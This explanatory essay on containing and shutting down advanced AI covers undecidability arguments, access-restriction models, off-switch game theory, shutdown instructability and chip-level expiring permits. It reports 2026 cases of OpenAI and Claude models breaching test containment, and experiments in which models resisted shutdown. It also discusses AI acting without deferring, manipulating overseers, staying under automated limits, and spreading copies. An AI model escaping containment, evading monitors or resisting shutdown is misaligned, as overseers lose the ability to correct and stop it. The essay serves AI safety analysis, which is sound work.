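Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Suppose one could, and call it Halt. Someone could then write a program that uses Halt to predict its own behavior and does the opposite, running forever if Halt predicts that it will stop and stopping if Halt predicts that it won't. Halt is wrong about this program either way, so Halt can't exist.

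Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to harm:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can examine any program and input, and always reports correctly whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful step. If T runs forever, it never gets there. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops.
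4. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops. Since no program can tell this for every T and I, Harm can't exist.

Extending this result to superintelligence requires assuming that such a system can run any program and that at least one harmful operation is available to it. A keeper who had to permit every harmless action and block every harmful one would need Harm, so no program can do the keeper's job perfectly.

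The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on the AI being more capable than its overseers. HaltHarm can be a few lines of code on an old laptop. Even tiny programs can be hard to predict. When the paper appeared, researchers still hadn't proved whether about 40 very simple computing machines, each with only five internal states, would ever stop. Alfonseca accepts that the difficulty is general. He told Yuan (2021) that full control of human-level AI would be impossible too, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances.

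The theorem also concerns all programs, while a keeper has to contain only one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers already verify particular programs, including some that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such methods work only for restricted programs, and that a superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty would be too general for them. CSER answers that developers could build a very capable system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, though it concedes that the consequences of running a complex system may still be hard to predict in practice.

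A keeper doesn't have to be right about everything either. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that Turing's result allows a checker that answers correctly for some programs and gives no answer for others. A cautious keeper can refuse any program the checker can't verify. Alfonseca and colleagues say that keepers must accept at least a small error rate, but this keeper's errors could all be refusals of safe programs.

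Refusing every plan the keeper cannot verify makes a system less useful, and a wider capability gap increases the loss. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 plans, of which 990 are harmless. If the keeper can verify 900 of them, it refuses 90 harmless plans. If a more capable system proposes 1,000 plans, also with 990 harmless, but they are so intricate that the keeper can verify only 200, it refuses 790 harmless plans. The keeper is equally safe in both cases but has much more reason to relax the rule in the second.

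Finally, the proof assumes that a harmful operation is available to the program. Restricting access is meant to make that assumption false. An owner who removes the operation doesn't need to predict whether the program would have used it. Removing it completely is hard for a system that talks to people, but computability theory doesn't rule it out.

### Luuk's case for restricting access first

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, thinks governments should rely mainly on restrictions of this kind. His *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (November 2026) divides a system's impact into three parts:

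impact = IKC + KC + C

I stands for intelligence, K for useful knowledge, and C for control, meaning the actions the system is able and permitted to take. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The first term covers what the system achieves by discovering things, the second what it achieves by following known methods, and the third what it can do through access alone. Luuk illustrates the third term with a leader of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm. He illustrates the role of knowledge with Archimedes, who was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity without the mathematics and measurements of the next two thousand years.

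The formula can also be written C(1 + K + IK). Removing all control reduces the impact to zero, while removing all intelligence reduces it by at most a third. The formula therefore assumes that control matters most, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim. Luuk describes it as an accounting device, not a calibrated law.

Luuk's argument about speed is more substantial. A fast catastrophe, within minutes or a couple of weeks, requires a superintelligent system that already has the necessary knowledge or gains it quickly, quickly uses it to take control of something dangerous, and misuses that control. If any of these steps fails, the catastrophe can't happen this way. Luuk thinks the first step usually fails in physical fields because experiments are slow. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but did not detect it until 2012.

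He then limits how far intelligence can speed up a search. Imagine an agent choosing which idea to test next. With probability b it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random, in which case it finds a productive idea with probability r. The more intelligent of two agents finds its next productive idea faster by a factor of

M = (b_high + (1 − b_high)r) / (b_low + (1 − b_low)r)

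For b_high = 0.9, b_low = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the factor is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. It approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9 if almost every idea is useless, and falls to 1 if every idea is productive, because picking well then no longer helps.

The ceiling of 9 comes from the choice of 0.1 for the weaker agent. If people picked the best idea less than 1% of the time (b_low = 0.009), the ceiling would be 100. The formula also assumes that both agents take the same time to run each test. If the stronger agent could also test 100 times faster, its advantage in the first example would be about 480.

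Luuk tested these ideas in a simulation in which agents search among 100 possible discoveries, some of which depend on others, mixed with up to 900 useless ideas. In some versions, ten of the discoveries on which the most others depend need authorisation, which makes each take 20 times as long in a digital setting and five times as long in a physical one. The table gives the average time, in units of one digital test, that each agent took to make every gain it could.

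| Setting | Regular agent (b = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (b = 0.9) | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital, no authorisation | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no authorisation | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

In the digital setting, mandatory authorisation cut the superintelligent agent's speed advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. It delayed the regular agent by 56 time units and the superintelligent agent by 41, but the delay was proportionally greater for the superintelligent agent, which would otherwise have finished in 10.5 units. Even with authorisation, the superintelligent agent finished well before the regular agent did without it.

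The same figures give some support for limiting intelligence. In the digital setting, requiring authorisation made the superintelligent agent take about five times as long, while lowering its intelligence to the regular level made it take nearly nine times as long. Doing both made it take 14 times as long.

Luuk recognises that lower intelligence causes long delays in every scenario, but argues that nobody could reduce a system's intelligence in time if it were improving itself quickly, and that restricting access would also work if it were improving slowly. This is a good reply to plans to weaken a system that is already running. A compute cap avoids the problem because it applies before training. His other objections do apply to a cap: a weaker system is less useful, someone else may build a stronger one, and even an unintelligent system can do harm if it has enough access.

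Luuk's evidence for restricting knowledge is weaker. He says that agents with less initial knowledge took longer. But the superintelligent agent took 13.1 units in a scenario where it began with 70% of the discoveries, and 10.5 in the digital setting, where it began with 10%. Those scenarios differ in other ways too. He mentions a further test that changed only the initial knowledge and supported his claim, but he doesn't give the figures. It would also be hard to keep dangerous knowledge from a general model that has learned from much of the internet, though owners can withhold passwords and details of their own security.

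The simulation's main weakness is that its barriers always hold. An agent can put off an authorisation but can't bypass it. If the superintelligent agent could bypass all ten while the regular agent had to wait, its advantage would rise to 146/10.5, or about 14 times, which is more than with no barriers. A badly designed barrier could therefore slow the people defending a system more than the AI attacking it.

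Luuk accepts that restricting access is ultimately futile, and only alignment remains, if every complex system has a flaw leading to critical powers and a superintelligence will find it. He doesn't think this follows from superintelligence, because the system would also need the means to exploit the flaw before people responded. He concedes that restrictions are weakest in purely digital settings, where a system can test ideas at the speed of a computer. Bank transfers and changes to cloud services may need no physical step. He recommends adding one, such as a key that a person has to turn, and limiting AI systems to giving advice except for kinds of action that someone has approved.

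### The failures of 2026

Containment failed at two leading developers in 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest case was in April, about three months before a review found all three on 23 and 24 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

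The simplest explanation for the containment breaches at Anthropic and OpenAI is faulty set-up. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that a configuration error had given Anthropic's models access to the open internet, so they had no barrier to defeat. Tarre's *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against high-risk cyber activity for its test. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* argues that the models were doing what people had told them to do, and that OpenAI should perhaps have cut such a powerful model off from networks altogether.

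But the set-up can't be the whole explanation, because a model from a few years earlier with the same internet access would probably not have got into anyone's systems. The OpenAI models also got out through a previously unknown flaw, so in that one respect they outdid the people who built the barrier. This capability gap was narrow, and it was in a field where the developers were deliberately testing for strength. It is not evidence that the models were better than their overseers in general.

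Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three Claude models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that their targets were real. The models' conduct therefore mattered as well as their access, which is a reason to combine containment with alignment.

The models' speed and cunning contributed little to the delays in discovery. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the three breached organisations hadn't noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Anthropic eventually found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. A random check of 2% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them.

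Layered containment may have helped in other cases. OpenAI's investigation found further escapes, which the company believes were limited and stayed inside its own network, according to Observator News' *OpenAI a vrut să afle cum doi dintre agenţii lor au "evadat"*. If so, an outer barrier held after an inner one had failed. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios article cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That figure is hard to interpret because unexpected behaviour need not involve a breach of containment.

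The four known intrusions show how little room for error containment leaves, but not that it is hopeless, because better set-up would probably have prevented all of them. If a developer runs 1,000 test environments and has a 99.9% chance of configuring each one correctly, there is a 63% chance that at least one is faulty. The fault may never matter with a weak model, but a model that is good at breaking into computer systems is much more likely to find and use it.

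## How emergency shutdown works and when it fails

When containment fails, overseers may still be able to prevent serious harm by shutting the system down. They have to notice the problem, decide to act, and reach and stop every copy of the system before it does that harm. They then have to manage without the system until its owners repair or replace it. If they can't manage without it, the shutdown may itself do serious harm.

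Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's suppliers starts sending money to the wrong accounts, fast enough to use up the company's cash in six hours. Staff notice after three hours, take two hours to decide what to do, spend half an hour finding every server the agent runs on, and stop them all in ten minutes, with 20 minutes to spare. If the decision had taken three hours because a manager was asleep, they would have been too late. A faster off switch would have saved ten minutes at most. If the agent had worked ten times as fast, the money would have been gone in 36 minutes, long before anyone noticed.

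Chin and colleagues describe similar failures in control generally: warning signs can lag behind events, decision-makers can freeze, and an intervention can come at the wrong time or not reach far enough. Automatic limits can save some time because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a safeguard can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. For example, the company's bank could freeze its account whenever payments exceeded a set amount per hour. But this would also freeze it on busy days, and an agent that knew the limit could stay just below it.

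Reaching every copy gets harder as the number of copies grows. If a shutdown has a 99.9% chance of stopping each of 1,000 copies, it has only a 37% chance of stopping them all. If one copy survives and the number of copies doubles every day, there will be more than 1,000 again in ten days.

Stopping every copy of the agent may not end the harm either. If the agent has already placed orders with suppliers' automated systems, those systems will keep filling the orders.

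### Six factors in the ability to intervene

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines intervention capacity as people's practical ability to interrupt a dangerous process, and names six factors that affect it. The table gives the paper's definition of each factor and applies it to the payments agent.

| Factor | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Localisation | "Ability to localize the relevant process" | Staff know which servers the agent runs on |
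| Observability | "Observability of consequential behavior" | Every payment appears in a log that people check |
| Authority | "Availability of effective intervention authority" | Someone on duty can stop payments without asking the board |
| Isolation | "Ability to isolate or interrupt relevant components" | Staff can disconnect the agent from the payment software |
| Dependence | "Dependence of important functions on the system" | Suppliers go unpaid while the agent is off |
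| Fallback | "Availability of independent fallback capacity" | Clerks can pay urgent invoices by hand |

Dependence makes intervention harder, while the other five factors generally make it easier. The analysis gives no formula for combining them, and adding them up would be misleading because a single weakness can make intervention fail. For example, a company with excellent logs and a reliable off switch can't stop its agent at night if nobody on duty has the authority to use the switch.

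Backup copies of a system keep a service running when one machine breaks, but if the system itself is dangerous, responders have more copies to stop.

A capability gap mainly affects observability, localisation and isolation, because a more capable system may be better at hiding what it does, copying itself elsewhere or getting around a barrier. Authority and fallback depend more on how well the owners have prepared.

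### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Shutdown is harder if the machine tries to prevent it, and almost any goal could give it a reason to. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, the AI wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options:

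- act at once, bypassing the person;
- switch itself off, which scores 0;
- defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the AI off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 if it is good for the person and −10 if it is bad. If the AI is 60% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

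0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is better than acting if e is below 40%. The table gives the results for other levels of confidence.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Deferring is best if the person errs less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | −4 | 3 | 30% of the time |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
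| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

At 30% confidence, the AI's best alternative to deferring is to switch itself off. In every row, the AI does best by deferring when the person is less likely to be wrong than the AI would be deciding alone. The AI therefore has less reason to defer as its knowledge improves, even though its only goal is still to do what is best for the person.

If the AI's confidence is justified, the person is better off letting it act alone. The danger is unjustified confidence. Suppose a good action scores 10, a bad one scores −10, and a blocked one scores 0. The AI is 95% sure of its actions but only 60% of them are good, and the person errs 10% of the time. The AI will act without asking and score 2 on average, when deferring would have scored 5. People who understand the problem less well than the AI may be unable to tell whether its confidence is justified.

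Higher stakes can restore the AI's reason to defer. If a bad action does 100 units of harm instead of 10, an AI that is 95% sure its action is good should defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time. This works only if the AI recognises how bad the outcome could be.

Sometimes an AI should not defer to a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. A superintelligence might likewise consider adults unfit to control its off switch.

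The original off-switch game assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. That seems doubtful when they can't understand the AI's proposed action at all. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic, and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of errors.

Developers could try to keep an AI uncertain about what a person wants, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the AI has to choose from. They also warn that even an uncertain AI may not allow shutdown if it can learn about the person's wishes in other ways, because it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

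The game also assumes that the AI loses nothing by asking. When the AI is 95% confident, deferring to a perfect judge gains it only half a point, so it would act alone if the delay lost it one point. The loss from waiting is likely to be larger when a system works much faster than people do.

### When each side has private information

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't.

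In the paper's main example, an AI has code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
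| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average score of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs code for the old system without asking, and asks only about code for the new system, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI then bypasses the person half the time, even though both want the same thing and the person makes no mistakes.

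This works partly because the AI asks only when the code is for the new system, so the person can infer the code from the question. If the AI could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and the average score would rise to 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that partial improvements in communication, such as letting the AI send more kinds of message or giving the person more information, sometimes make the AI defer less. In one variant, the AI always asks a person who sees only the first digit of the system's version number. If the person sees the full number, the AI's best plan is to run one of two kinds of code without asking.

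An AI can always defer without loss to a person who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. As AI becomes more capable than people, the situation moves closer to the second case, though people may still know more about their own wishes. The AI could still leave the decision to people if it could explain all its relevant knowledge and they could understand the explanation.

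### Conditions for following shutdown instructions

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define the behaviour they want from a system without assuming any particular motive. They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: when the person asks for shutdown, the system and any agents it has created always stop.
- Vigilance: the system ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever the available information suggests that continuing would be worse than stopping.
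- Caution: on average, shutting the system down leaves people no worse off than a neutral baseline.

A system that meets all three conditions will not do harm on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks the system to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and stopping does no harm on average.

The conditions still allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that a system could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computation, as long as the overall result was good enough that the person had no reason to stop it.

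Someone who can't judge a system at all can still be vigilant by always asking for shutdown, but then the system is useless. With more information about what the system will do, the person can ask less often and still be vigilant.

Carey and Everitt compare methods for making a system accept shutdown. "Utility indifference" gives the system a compensating reward, so it has no reason to seek or avoid a shutdown request. "Causal indifference" makes it prepare for a request but plan as though its actions could not affect whether one comes.

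| Approach | Assumption about the system's goals | Possible failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off-switch game | It wants what is best for the person and is unsure what that is | It is overconfident, or the person errs too often |
| Private-information version | It shares the person's goal | It knows something it can't convey |
| Utility indifference | It pursues its task, with a reward that makes up for any shutdown | It creates other agents that don't stop when it does |
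| Causal indifference | It values both its task and obeying a request, but not influencing whether the request comes | It has no reason to keep the person properly informed |
| Shutdown instructability | It can have any goal that its behaviour serves within the three conditions | Developers can't tell whether it meets the conditions |

The last failure is hard to avoid because vigilance and caution depend on what is actually good for the person. If developers could specify that exactly, they could build a system to pursue it and would need an off switch much less. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or training systems to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

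These results are most useful as a list of things that can go wrong. Developers shape a language model's behaviour through training rather than by writing a precise goal into it, so they can't choose a row of the table and implement it.

### Off switches, expiring permission and legal orders

A physical or legal mechanism can be useful even when nobody knows a system's goals. Aguirre's requirements for RT-3 systems include an off switch that nobody can remove. If the switch were only in the software around a model, anyone who stole the weights could run them without it. A switch that still worked after the weights were stolen would probably have to be built into the chips.

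An off switch needs someone to press it, but Aguirre also describes using the chip controls discussed earlier to make permission to run expire unless a "governor" renews it, so that a model stops by default. This helps most with reaching every copy, since responders can stop copies on controlled chips without finding them, by no longer renewing permission.

The length of each permit determines how quickly this works. If permits last 24 hours and expire at different times, copies will run for another 12 hours on average after the governor stops renewing permits, and the last will run for up to 24. With hourly permits, every copy would stop within an hour, but an hour-long fault at the governor could also stop every useful system that relied on it.

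Sharing permission among several governors creates a similar trade-off. Suppose permits are renewed hourly and there are five governors, each unreachable for 1% of renewals, independently of the others. If all five must sign, about 5% of renewals will fail by accident, which is more than one a day. If only three must sign, accidental failures will happen about once every 12 years, but stopping a dangerous system will take three refusals instead of one.

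Expiring permission has no effect on copies running on chips without the controls. It also works only if the governors notice the danger and agree to act, so it does little to speed up those first two steps of a shutdown.

Legal powers help mainly by settling who may order a halt. Aguirre proposes legislation that would let judges stop training or inference that poses a public danger. His plan for compute caps would begin with a US pause, but that would only be a request. A court order could work well against a training run that takes months. It would be much too slow for the payments agent, and a foreign company might ignore it. Even a company that obeyed would need a way to reach and stop every copy.

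In early 2025, the research organisation RAND surveyed 24 American experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure for preventing AI catastrophes. The experts had limited optimism about whether most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and they grew more sceptical over three rounds of questions, according to RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*.

### Planning for an emergency

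RAND also ran an exercise, described in *Infinite Potential*, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response.

According to RAND, the participants didn't learn until the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. By then the agents were spreading through digital infrastructure around the world. The exercise's designers chose that delay, so it isn't a forecast, but it is plausible, because OpenAI took about a week to connect the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. If a rogue system doubled its copies every day, one copy would become 128 in a week.

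Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, considers what a government could do once such a system had spread around the world. He examines three extreme options that one country might be able to carry out quickly by itself:

- set off a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, so that its electromagnetic pulse damages electronics over a wide area;
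- shut down the global internet;
- deploy specialised AI tools against the rogue system.

None of these is reliable, and each could do enormous damage of its own, according to a summary of the paper in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

People might consider measures such as an internet shutdown because, as Vox notes in an article on Vermeer's research, current models already run across several data centres, and a rogue AI could copy itself to any server it had access to. But a shutdown would mainly isolate the copies. A copy in a data centre with power could keep running on the local network, while the people trying to find it would have lost much of their ability to communicate. Expiring permission would help, because a controlled chip cut off from its governor would soon stop.

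Preparation is likely to achieve more than any of these last resorts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that a shutdown plan has to identify what to stop, who can authorise it, how connected systems will respond, and which services must continue by other means. A company could write such a plan for its own agents now, but if a system were spread across many companies and countries, they would all need to agree in advance on who could order a shutdown.

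### When people can't afford to switch a system off

Owners who depend on a system may be afraid to shut it down, even when the switch works. Suppose shutting down a bank's AI for a day would cost £50 million, and the bank suspects that the system is about to cause a £1 billion loss, which the shutdown would prevent. On cost alone, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is above 5%. If the bank relied on the system more heavily, so that a day without it cost £200 million, the chance would have to be above 20%.

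Dependence on the system therefore delays the decision to shut it down and makes the shutdown more painful. Managers who need stronger evidence will usually wait longer, and the system may do the damage in the meantime. The bank may also ignore losses to other people, and would then wait longer than the public would want.

Without Carey and Everitt's condition of caution, an obedient system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If letting a system continue would cause 10 units of harm and stopping it would cause 20, even a vigilant person would leave it running. The system need not have planned this, since its owners can make it indispensable by giving it one useful job after another.

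Cutting the power to some systems is dangerous in itself. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that runs an electricity network. Ideally, such a system would hand control back to people in an orderly way before it stopped, but this takes time and requires the cooperation of the system that people have just decided not to trust.

The best remedy is a fallback that doesn't depend on the system. If the bank had staff and simpler software that could do 80% of the work, a day's shutdown would cost £10 million instead of £50 million, and a 1% chance of the loss would justify shutting down. A second service built on the same model isn't an independent fallback, because it may have the same fault and an order to stop every copy of the model would stop it too.

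Fallbacks cost money even when nothing goes wrong, so a bank under competitive pressure will be tempted to cut them. Staff also lose their skills if they never do the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that what matters is whether people can take a job back from an AI in practice, not whether they have the right to. The bank could test this by switching the system off on a quiet day and seeing how well its staff cope.
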